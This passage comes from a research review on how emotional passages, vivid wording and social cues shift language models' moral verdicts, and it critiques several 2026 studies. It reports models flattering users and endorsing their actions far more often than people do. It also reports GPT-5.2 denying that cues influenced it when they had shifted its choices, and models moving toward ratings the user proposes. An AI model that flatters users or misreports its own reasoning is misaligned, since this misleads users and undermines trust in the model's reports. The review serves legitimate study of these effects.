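Four people also rated the three versions of 100 situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four gave higher ratings with positive emotions and lower ratings with negative ones. Anger changed each person's average rating by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Remorse raised the ratings of all four people, as it did for most models.

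Saim and Jiang conclude that people's judgments do not shift systematically as the models' do, and they call this difference an alignment gap. Their human group had only four people, too few to establish this. The average shifts of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were also no larger than those of the human group, so any gap mainly concerns the other models.

### Passages unrelated to the case

A narrator's feelings nearly always reveal something about the narrator. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* reduces this problem by putting the emotion in unrelated material. The study used 30 short passages and 30 images, with ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative examples of each. The passages came from a collection of personal stories that readers had scored for valence. The researchers excluded extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone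 from their usual duties, and rewrote the stories in the second person.

One positive passage describes a slow Saturday breakfast with the newspaper. A neutral one describes brushing out a stiff hairdo after a party, and a negative one describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs your sleeve at a train station. After the passage, the word "Later" introduces the moral question.

The neutral passages are a control, because any added text might change an answer. The table shows the average probability of the moral choice in the unambiguous cases from MoralChoice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

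| Model | No passage | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Negative passages lowered Llama's probability of making the moral choice by about 30 points, but neutral passages lowered it by 21, so only the remaining nine points can come from valence. For the other three models, the probability was one to three points lower with negative passages than with neutral ones. The gap was larger in additional tests of two other Gemma models, at 14 points for the 1B version and 11 for the 27B version. Neutral passages hardly affected these two models, so almost all of their change came from the negative content. In the three models that could process images, negative images lowered the probability by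 less than 1.5 points compared with neutral ones.

Most of the 10-to-21-point shift in ambiguous dilemmas probably has little to do with emotion, because the neutral control passages shifted judgments nearly as much as the negative ones. Qwen3-4B's average shift, ignoring direction, was 20.4 points with negative passages, such as a story about a threatening stranger, and 20.2 with neutral ones, such as a story about brushing one's hair. GPT-4.1's average shifts were 11.4 and 10.2 points.

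Valence had a much larger effect on Norm Bank, where the models judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability of "wrong".

| Model | No passage | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |

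Negative passages raised the probability of "wrong" by between 24 points (Llama) and 53 points (Gemma) compared with neutral ones. Each of the ten negative passages raised this probability on average across models. The results may differ from those on MoralChoice partly because of where the passages appeared. On Norm Bank they were in the system message, so the unpleasant experience happened to "you", the judge, whereas in MoralChoice they were in the user's question and the experience happened to the person who had to act.

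Gemma answered "wrong" 99.7% of the time, so it was hardly distinguishing one situation from another. This suggests another explanation, that the tone of the passage carried over into the answer. The paper mentions this as a possible cause, and other researchers have found the same tendency outside ethics. The methods section says the models chose between letters, which would make a pull towards negative words less likely, but the prompt in the appendix asks for the phrases "It's good", "It's acceptable" or "It's wrong". A control with non-moral questions, such as whether a chair is good, acceptable or poor, would show whether the effect is specific to moral judgment.

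On 250 long posts from r/AmItheAsshole, negative passages didn't reliably make models harsher towards the narrator. GPT-4.1's probability of blaming only the narrator rose from 8% after neutral passages to 12% after negative ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Qwen3-4B's fell from 63% to 37%, and it usually blamed the other person instead. Llama's probability hardly changed.

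### Incidental emotion in people

Psychologists call an emotion incidental when its source has nothing to do with the judgment. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) reviews the best-known experiments. In 2005, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often". The participants judged an act more harshly when its description contained the word. Later experiments used a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk and a revolting film clip, and several also found harsher judgments. Others found no effect, including a repeat of one experiment that was much more likely than the original to detect it.

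Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 results and found that disgust had an average effect on moral judgment of 0.11 standard deviations, enough to turn an even split of opinion into about 54 to 46. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Correcting the published studies for missing results lowered their average to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments had other flaws. According to the 2024 paper *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, it is still unclear whether the effect can be replicated and whether it is unique to disgust.

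Other unpleasant feelings may matter as much as disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely. However, *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2018) found no significant effect of sadness or anger in six experiments with 727 people. Happiness made people less sensitive to moral rules but did not change how much they cared about consequences. This gives little reason to expect a cheerful passage to make a model follow moral rules more closely.

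Being easily disgusted is more clearly linked to moral judgment than a passing feeling of disgust is. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted also tend to judge more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. This does not show that disgust causes harsher judgment, because, as Landy and Goodwin point out, people with strict standards may notice more dirt and bad manners and so feel disgusted more often.

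The models' shifts on Norm Bank are far larger than any in the pooled human results, although the tasks differ. A model that becomes harsher after reading about a bad smell is therefore not simply reproducing a well-established human bias. It may instead have learned this pattern from text in which unpleasant events and disapproval often appear together.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the claims about humans more directly by either telling Qwen3-4B to feel an emotion or adding a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activations. Disgust led the model to condemn acts more strongly with both methods, and anger led it to assign harsher punishments. But a model told to feel an emotion may just be role-playing. In an example from a gambling task, the model reasoned that the bet was worth taking, but that it should refuse because the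 user wanted it to show fear.

The unrelated passages could work in a similar way, because they describe events that happened to "you". In one written-out piece of reasoning, Qwen3-4B included the possibility that a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. The question in MoralChoice is "Which of the following would you do?", which a model could interpret as a request to predict what someone in that mood would do. This explanation fits Norm Bank less well, because the task there is to give an evaluation.

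### Emotional stories when a rule decides

An emotional story has much less effect when a clear rule determines the answer. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested this with the same kind of controls as the study of unrelated passages. They wrote nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, each with a correct decision under stated rules. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the minimum is 680, so the model should refuse. One version adds a vivid account of the applicant's hardship. Another adds a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. A third raises the score to 700 to check that the model changes its decision when it should.

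Chun and Elkins tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several small open models. On average, emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points compared with neutral text (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Decisions differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, with roughly equal numbers changing in each direction. Chun and Elkins also varied how emotional the stories were, which the experiments on moral judgments did not. The shift was −0.1 points for the mildest stories, +0.6 for moderate ones and −0.6 for the strongest, so stronger emotion did not have a larger effect.

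The models did respond to relevant facts. They made the right decision in 82% of the versions with changed evidence, and in nearly all such versions of the loan and triage cases, but in two of the grade appeals they were right only 44% and 55% of the time. The lack of an emotional effect means less in those two cases because the models often failed to respond to relevant evidence.

The main prompts told the models to ignore the applicant's story, which could explain the result. Chun and Elkins removed that instruction in another experiment, and the shift was still only +1.0 points. When they then removed the rules against personal stories and placed the story among the admissible facts, the shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They treat shifts within three points as negligible, but the interval includes larger effects.

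Across five immigration cases, the average shift was small but statistically clear, at +0.8 points. Most models barely changed, but Llama 3 8B became 6.1 points more favourable. In a case about an asylum deadline, stories of torture and persecution had no effect on any model.

Chun and Elkins say that the effect is about a hundred times smaller than in people, but nobody tested people on their nine cases. The human figures come from other framing experiments and from studies of jurors told to disregard evidence. Jurors have a harder task, because evidence that a court excludes can still bear on whether the defendant is guilty, while hardship has no bearing on whether 672 is below 680.

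When the rules are clear, the model's probabilities can also change without affecting its decision. Suppose a model gives approval a probability of 0.1%. If a sad story adds 1 to the log-odds of approval, the probability rises to only about 0.3%, and the decision almost never changes. The same shift would change the decision much more often in a close case. The main experiment therefore shows that emotional stories rarely change clear-cut decisions, but it can't rule out an effect on close ones.

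Chun and Elkins tested three cases without a clear answer and found an average shift of +2.3 points (interval −2.7 to +7.1). The largest shift, +8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9), came when a model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress". That interval is wide enough to fit both no effect and a large one. The broken promise about the dog is closer to the student's case than to the mortgage, in that personal quarrels are seldom decided by a number like a credit score.

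## Vivid and sensory detail

Vivid writing is concrete, sensory and immediate. "A terrier" is more concrete than "a pet", "its claws clicked on the tiles" adds a sound, and the present tense makes an event seem closer. Vividness is separate from valence, since a vivid scene can be pleasant, like the slow Saturday breakfast in one of the unrelated passages in the emotion experiments. It is also separate from the severity of the harm, although writers often use vivid detail to show how bad something was. "Burns covered 40% of her body" conveys a terrible injury with no sensory detail.

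### Adding detail without adding facts

Extra detail can easily suggest new facts. In the vivid version of the broken promise about the dog, for example, the added details were meant to be irrelevant to who was in the wrong, but a reader could draw a conclusion from each of them.

| Detail | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|
| "over the hiss of the coffee machine" | The narrator works in a café, perhaps for low pay, and needed the shift. |
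| "rang my brother" | The narrator broke the news by phone, which is more considerate than a text message. |
| "whose claws I could hear clicking" | The dog is lively, so finding another sitter could be hard. |
| "slid a blue suitcase back under the bed" | The brother had already taken the suitcase out, so he was getting ready to leave. |

The first two inferences help the narrator, and the last two make the cancellation look worse. Every detail gives some information because it rules out some possibilities. A more realistic aim is to add only details that would not change a careful reader's view of the harm, the intentions or the available alternatives. Researchers can check this by asking people to rate all three separately for each version. They also need to control which side of the conflict the details favour, so that opposite shifts do not cancel out.

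### Vivid wording in the FRAGILE benchmark

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested vividness on a large scale. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 choices between two options: 15,736 conflicts between social roles, 6,725 US Supreme Court cases, 1,156 moral dilemmas and 453 decisions about which patient to treat first. It uses three framings:

- Value-tinted narration rewrites the scenario to emphasise a value that favours one option. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
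- Time horizon presents the consequences of an option as immediate or as long-term.
- Vividness turns an option into an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

The researchers designed each framing to move the model away from its original choice. For vividness, they rewrote the option the model had rejected and left its preferred option unchanged. The rewriting instructions specified dynamic verbs, the present tense and physical phrasing, so the test concerns action and immediacy more than sights, sounds or smells.

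GPT-4.1 mini scored every rewrite from 1 to 5 on whether it preserved the facts, showed the intended framing, avoided open advocacy and read naturally. Vivid rewrites averaged 4.92 for preserving facts and rewrites with value-tinted narration averaged 4.44, and three human raters gave similar scores. However, a rewrite could pass with a 3, which allowed one or two changes to minor details, and GPT-4.1 mini had instructions not to count added imagery as a factual change.

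Even some rewrites with full marks changed the facts of the case. In one vivid rewrite, a judge instructing a jury learns that the Supreme Court has just overturned a key precedent. The original was "must stop immediately", but the rewrite is "You halt right there, mid-sentence", which turns an obligation to stop into a decision already made. In a value-tinted rewrite about sacrificing a child to prevent a disaster, the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it", while the original left open whether other actions would too. Some of the effect of value-tinted narration therefore probably comes from changed facts.

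The main experiment used three small models. Each answered every version ten times at temperature 0.7, and the majority answer counted as its decision. The researchers made paraphrases for a baseline by translating the texts into another language and back. The table gives the flip rate for each framing, followed by the rate for paraphrases.

| Framing | Model | All cases (framed / paraphrased) | Moral dilemmas (framed / paraphrased) |
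|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% / 18.0% | 38.0% / 14.3% |
| Value-tinted | Mistral 7B | 36.3% / 21.4% | 33.4% / 12.4% |
| Value-tinted | Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% / 21.5% | 42.6% / 13.1% |
| Time horizon | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% / 23.3% | 11.5% / 15.5% |
| Time horizon | Mistral 7B | 23.0% / 15.9% | 9.9% / 13.2% |
| Time horizon | Qwen2.5 7B | 37.9% / 19.8% | 26.1% / 13.3% |
| Vividness | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% / 18.5% | 12.9% / 12.7% |
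| Vividness | Mistral 7B | 8.6% / 11.3% | 9.6% / 8.8% |
| Vividness | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0% / 14.0% | 12.5% / 9.2% |

Value-tinted narration flipped roughly twice as many decisions as paraphrasing did. Vividness flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing overall, and at most about three percentage points more in the moral dilemmas. The effect of time horizon came largely from the medical cases, where it flipped 55 to 79% of decisions. Some of those changes may be justified, because an urgent need is a good reason to treat a patient first. In the moral dilemmas, time horizon flipped more decisions than paraphrasing did only for Qwen.

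The paper's headline figure, an average flip rate of 28.6%, matches Llama's average across the three framings. Across all nine combinations of model and framing, the average is about 28% for framed versions and 18% for paraphrases, so framing adds about ten percentage points, none of which come from vividness.

### Equal flip rates with unequal shifts

Hwang and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities moved. They added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the two options and called a shift large if the total was at least 0.3. Because one option gains what the other loses, this means each probability changed by at least 15 percentage points. (An appendix describes the threshold as 30 points, which fits a different version of the formula.) Under vivid wording, 8 to 13% of all decisions flipped with a large shift, compared with 1 to 10% under paraphrase.

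Larger shifts need not produce more flips. Suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.55 in 15 decisions and 0.95 in another 85:

| | 15 close decisions | 85 clear decisions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.95 | – |
| Paraphrase lowers each probability by 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 15% |
| Vivid wording lowers each probability by 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 15% |

The same 15 decisions flip both times, because a flip requires only that the probability fall below 0.5. In a collection with many decisions near 0.65, the vivid wording would flip far more of them than the paraphrase would. Vividness can therefore have an effect even when its flip rate is no higher than the baseline.

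The evidence for larger shifts is fairly weak, though. For Mistral and Qwen, vividness produced only two or three percentage points more large-shift flips than paraphrase did. For Llama the gap was eight points (9.2% against 1.0%), but another table in the paper gives 3.8% instead of 9.2%. The paper also reports that the shifts under vivid wording were highly statistically significant, but it tested only whether the average distance between two sets of probabilities was greater than zero. Since a distance can't be negative, random variation alone would produce a significant result.

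The appendices extend the comparison to six model families, and the average gap between vividness and paraphrase is again close to zero. The framings ranked in the same order for two commercial models. Vividness flipped 7.3% of GPT-4o mini's decisions and 15.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, while value-tinted narration flipped 30.5% and 40.6%, respectively.

The results for a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, are hard to believe. Its flip rate was 85 to 87% under every framing, while choosing between two options at random would give a rate of only about 50%. More than half of its decisions also flipped under vivid wording with only a small shift in probability, which could happen only if most of those decisions started near an even split. A mistake in matching the option labels seems more likely than an effect of framing, so this experiment gives no reliable evidence about how vividness affects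 larger models.

In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, combining value-tinted narration with vividness flipped 28.1% of decisions, fewer than the 39.9% for value-tinted narration alone in the main experiment. The two tests may have used different mixes of cases, but the results don't suggest that vividness strengthens the effect of value-tinted narration.

### One named child or millions of people

Charities often describe a single person in detail instead of giving statistics. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to spend more on saving a particular, known person than on saving an equal number of unidentified people. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, discussed four possible causes, including vividness. Another is that people respond to proportions as well as numbers. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) explain in *Sympathy and callousness*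 that ten deaths cause more concern in a community of 200 than in a large population. A single named child can seem like the whole group in need.

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 language models for the effect in ten experiments, collecting about 52,000 answers. In the basic experiment, the prompt told the model it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars. In one version, the money would help Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. The other version gave figures for food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. Both texts came from the study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic.

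On average, the models gave $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the millions, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations. Individual models differed widely:

| Model | To the named child | To the millions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

The effect varies so much between models that the average depends heavily on which ones the study included. If each of the 16 models counts as one observation, the mean effect is 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.79. The interval includes zero, so there may be no general effect.

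The results for individual models are also less certain than the number of trials suggests. For every model with a complete set of answers, the average donations at each temperature are exact multiples of 20 cents. This would happen if a model's answer to each of the five texts in a condition never changed between runs. A hundred trials would then provide about as much information as ten. The effect also reversed direction with temperature in two models. GPT-5.2 gave the named child 40 cents more at temperature 0 and a dollar less at 0.7, while GPT-OSS-120B gave the named child less at 0 and more at 0.7.

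Raiyan describes the average effect in models as about twice the size of the effect in people. The human figure, 0.10 standard deviations, comes from a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which also found almost no effect for identified groups. A later replication of the original donation study found no effect on hypothetical donations, the kind the models made. The comparison is therefore between an uncertain average for models and a small, disputed effect in people.

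Even a reliable gap would not be a pure framing effect, because the two texts describe different situations. The text about Rokia says that the gift will change her life for the better and mentions food, education and medical care. The other text has no comparable description of what a donation would achieve, so someone with $5 to donate could reasonably prefer to give it to the child.

The gap was larger in an experiment with richer descriptions. Models donated an average of $4.08 when the text described Emily, a freckled girl from Appalachia with a dog called Biscuit, and $2.88 when it gave statistics about sick children in the region. But Emily's life was in danger, while the statistics referred to "serious, treatable illnesses", so the descriptions differed in severity as well as detail.

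Three other experiments by Raiyan come closer to isolating the effect of detail. In one, which kept the number of victims constant, models gave $3.33 to an unnamed child with severe malnutrition and $3.59 to a child with a name and a full description. For a group of eight children, the same change raised donations from $3.13 to $3.59. The full description of Rokia mentions her large brown eyes and two small braids, which have no bearing on her need. It also gives her weight as 28 pounds, which shows how ill she is.

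Another experiment added details about one child in steps. Stating that the child was seven raised donations by 38 cents, perhaps because a young child seems more vulnerable. Adding her sex, name and home town lowered them to $3.27, and a full story brought them back to $3.62, about the level reached with age alone. Identifying the child was therefore not enough to increase donations.

The test that added the least information compared the number of children to something familiar. Some versions described 100,000 hungry children as "enough to fill a large football stadium", which makes the number easier to imagine without changing the children's situation. These descriptions modestly increased donations for the two largest groups, 100,000 and three million. Even here, the model may have given more simply because it understood the scale better, which would be reasonable.

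### Concrete harm and activity inside a model

Vivid writing usually describes concrete events, so researchers have to separate the effect of sensory language from the effect of the events themselves. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, suggest that concrete harm to identifiable people engages a model's ethics-related features more than moral vocabulary does. They ran 54 moral prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and examined its neurons, the units of the network, using a tool from the research organisation Transluce that briefly describes the kind of text that activates each one.

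For each prompt, the researchers ranked the neurons by how active they were relative to their usual range and found the first whose description contained an ethical term. About 5% of the neurons on these lists had such descriptions. If these neurons were scattered at random, the first would typically appear around position 14.

| Prompt | Position of the first ethics-related neuron |
|---|---|
| Trolley problem, 31 variants | 3 (median) |
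| Stealing a drug to save a dying wife | 3 |
| Choosing who must leave a lifeboat | 5 |
| Government's role in healthcare | 43 |
| Ranking five moral foundations, such as care and fairness | 78 |

The trolley prompts contain almost no moral vocabulary, while the ranking task is full of it. Dasdan and colleagues also list exceptions. The first ethics-related neuron was at position 37 for a concrete scenario about implanting false memories in a dying child, but at position 2 for an abstract question about the role of the United States in the world.

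The researchers present the idea as a conjecture for several reasons. The prompts differed in topic, length and wording, and the study had no comparable non-moral prompts. The tool combined activity from reading the prompt with activity from writing the answer, so the ethics-related neurons may have responded to the model's own moral language. The researchers ran each prompt only once, and two nearly identical copies of the basic trolley prompt ranked fourth and second, so small differences in rank mean little. They did not alter any neurons, so the results can't show whether these neurons influenced the verdicts.

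The proposed test would vary how concrete the harm is while keeping the moral vocabulary fixed, and measure the model's activity before it starts to answer. Testing vividness would require a different comparison, because the trolley prompts involve concrete harm but describe it plainly. Researchers would have to keep the five people on the track and change only how much the prompt describes the sights and sounds of the scene.

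## Social pressure

People who describe a quarrel often add a social cue, such as whose side their friends took or which answer they hope to hear. The table shows five kinds of cue, each applied to the broken promise about the dog.

| Kind of cue | Example | When it could be evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | "Personally, I'd say I was in the right." | The user knows relevant facts that the message leaves out. |
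| Reported consensus | "Everyone I asked agrees with me." | The others heard both sides and made up their own minds. |
| Authority | "A family mediator told me I was right." | The mediator also spoke to the brother. |
| Emotional appeal to the model | "It would mean so much if you said I was right." | Hardly ever, since it shows only what the user wants. |
| Repeated pushback | "Are you sure? Think again." | The user has spotted a mistake but has not explained it. |

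An argument, unlike a social cue, gives a reason that the model can check against the case. One way to tell the two apart is to reverse the conclusion. "Everyone I asked says I was right" still makes sense if "right" becomes "wrong", but "I was right because my brother had time to find another sitter" doesn't, because the reason supports only one side. Researchers can therefore make the same social cue support either answer by changing only the conclusion, which they can't do with an argument.

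### The same cue in opposite directions

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, used this property. They gave models each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. The choices came from three benchmarks:

- In a triage task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality.
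- BBQ is a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes. The researchers removed the answer "unknown", so the model had to pick one of two groups.
- DailyDilemmas contains everyday conflicts. Here the cue favoured a value behind one of the options and did not name the option.

Four of the seven cues were a user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one group), an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy"), a survey result, and something the user had "heard somewhere". A fifth was a claim about what a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour. The other two, an instruction to play a member of the group and a set of three examples of choices in the group's favour, were less like social pressure. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning.

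In the table, a condition is one model facing one kind of choice with one kind of cue.

| | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in how often the model chose an option | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Average change when prompts without a cue ran again | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Neutral conditions that yielded more to one side | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
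| The same, corrected for the number of tests | 43.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Significant shifts that backfired | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The shifts are 5 to 14 times as large as the change between identical runs, so noise explains little of them. In an extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one age group 47% of the time on some BBQ questions. Adding one sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

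A condition counted as neutral if the model's choices without a cue did not differ detectably from an even split. In the triage task, a model can reach an even split by always saving the larger group, since each group is the larger one equally often. In about 40% of the neutral conditions in triage and BBQ, a cue for one group still moved the model's choices significantly more than the matching cue for the other, an asymmetry that a test without cues would have missed. The result for DailyDilemmas is much weaker, because a test at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 5% of conditions even if no asymmetry existed.

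In both triage and BBQ, about three quarters of GPT-5.2's significant shifts without reasoning backfired, or went against the cue, while DeepSeek's almost never did. Cues that cited surveys or hearsay backfired most often. Blandfort and colleagues read the models' written reasoning in the triage task and found that backfires typically came with remarks about fairness or discrimination. A request to favour one nationality may therefore lead a model to compensate by favouring the other. Open self-justification in the Reddit posts may have backfired for a similar reason, if it led the models to treat the narrator as less trustworthy.

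The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and, if so, whether it had worked. In 78% of the significant backfire trials, the model named the cue and denied that it had any effect. Most of these trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had only a few backfires, all in triage, and in 92% of them it said that the cue had affected its choice.

A model's denial that a cue influenced it can be true of a particular answer even when the cue clearly changed the overall rate, so the 78% is not necessarily the share of trials with a false denial. Suppose a model saves the young in 50% of runs without a cue and in 35% of runs with a cue in their favour. The cue may have changed as few as 15 answers in every 100, and the model might have given the other 85 anyway. The result still shows that a model's own report is a poor way to find out whether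 a cue had an effect.

### When the user suggests a rating

Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, tested whether GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, move towards a rating the user proposes. They used 25 short stories in which someone breaks a rule for an understandable reason. In one, a financial analyst uses unapproved software, believing it reduces errors. The models rated each story from −5 (not OK) to +5 (OK), 33 times without a cue from the user and 33 times with each of four cues. In the strong cues, the user claimed a "clear consensus" and proposed −5 or +5. In the mild cues, the user granted that the act had "some justification" and proposed −2 or +2.

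The paper concludes that negative cues moved ratings towards the user's number most consistently, while strongly positive cues hardly moved them. It measures how much closer the model's average rating came to that number, so a rise from −4 to −2 counts as agreement with a user whose number is negative, even though the model has become more lenient. The table instead shows how much the ratings rose or fell, calculated from the paper's averages for five areas of morality.

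| Model | Rating without a cue | User says −5 | User says −2 | User says +2 | User says +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −1.5 | −2.6 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −3.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

The strong cues support the paper's conclusion, but the mild ones do not. Proposing −5 lowered every model's ratings by more than a point, while proposing +5 changed them by 0.3 points or less, even though the ratings had more room to rise than to fall. With the mild cues, proposing +2 raised all three models' ratings, and proposing −2 made Nano more lenient. Mini may have copied the user's number, since its averages for the five areas all fell between −1.88 and −2.21 when the user proposed −2.

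The paper's own figures hide part of this pattern because of an apparent error. In the results for the full-size GPT-5.4, the signs for the +5 cue are reversed in all five areas. For stories about care and harm, for example, a rise from −2.35 to −2.03 appears as movement away from +5. The figures for the +2 cue do not match the average ratings either, and make the model look less responsive to mild approval than it was. (The table also corrects one of Mini's baselines, which conflicts with the rest of its results.)

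Mild approval may work better than strong approval because the mild cue mentions a justification. Every story contains one, so the cue draws attention to a reason and is partly an argument. The strong cue is also hard to believe, because it claims that everyone thinks breaking the rules is entirely fine. Zhou and colleagues explain the weak effect of positive cues differently, suggesting that training may make models more ready to caution than to permit. Their design can't show which explanation is right, because each cue combines an opinion with a number, and the strong ones add a claim about consensus. The sample is also small, with five stories per area.

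These stories describe other people's conduct, so the user is more like someone complaining about a colleague than someone defending themselves. On this evidence, a user who condemns a third party in strong terms is more likely to get agreement than one who excuses them in strong terms.

The study and the experiments by Blandfort and colleagues both used single-message prompts, so neither shows how repeated pushback affects verdicts. Zhou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hong and colleagues suggesting that models may gradually give up a position under sustained pressure, and recommend testing moral verdicts the same way.

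### Siding with the person who asks

A model can also side with users who have not asked for agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

The 49% figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%. But according to the paper, its chart of these results shows each model's difference from the 39% baseline, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that these differences run from 38 to 55 points, so even the least agreeable model endorsed about 77%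 of actions. The average difference was 48 points, which means the models endorsed about 87% on average, more than twice the human rate. The 49% figure may be the average of this 48 and the results from two other collections, 51% and 47%.

The 87% covers only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, not neutral or implicit ones. The typical model gave a clear answer to 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, also counted explicit endorsements as a share of all answers. By that measure, most models still endorsed the action more often than people did, but two small ones, from Qwen and Mistral, endorsed it less often. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

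The 51% is how often the models cleared the poster in 2,000 r/AmItheAsshole posts where the top comment had blamed the poster. Rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark from several of the same researchers, found an average of 42% across eight models. The human rate is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the top comment blamed the poster. Any disagreement with that comment counts as siding with the user, even if the model honestly disagrees or is reluctant to blame anyone. A model with that general reluctance would also excuse the brother whose trip fell through.

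Presenting the same conflict from each party's side can help separate leniency from taking sides. Zhou and colleagues summarise *ELEPHANT* as finding that models may endorse both sides of a dispute, depending on who is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive agreement, because a model that favours both opponents is judging inconsistently.

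That reasoning holds only if at least one party was at fault and both accounts contain the same facts. If nobody was at fault, a model that can answer only "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole" has to clear both parties. If each party leaves out their own worst moment, the model is judging two different cases. A third version, told by an outsider, would help show whether the model favours the person speaking. The similar comparison by Isley and colleagues found little or no such favouritism in newer models.

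### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who received support rated themselves one to two points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. They also rated the supportive replies as better.

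It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the support, because nobody received a neutral reply. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups could therefore come from the support, the condemnation, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition, and note that people often took neutral replies as support.

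Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no advice. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided immediately, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. Both chatbots used GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

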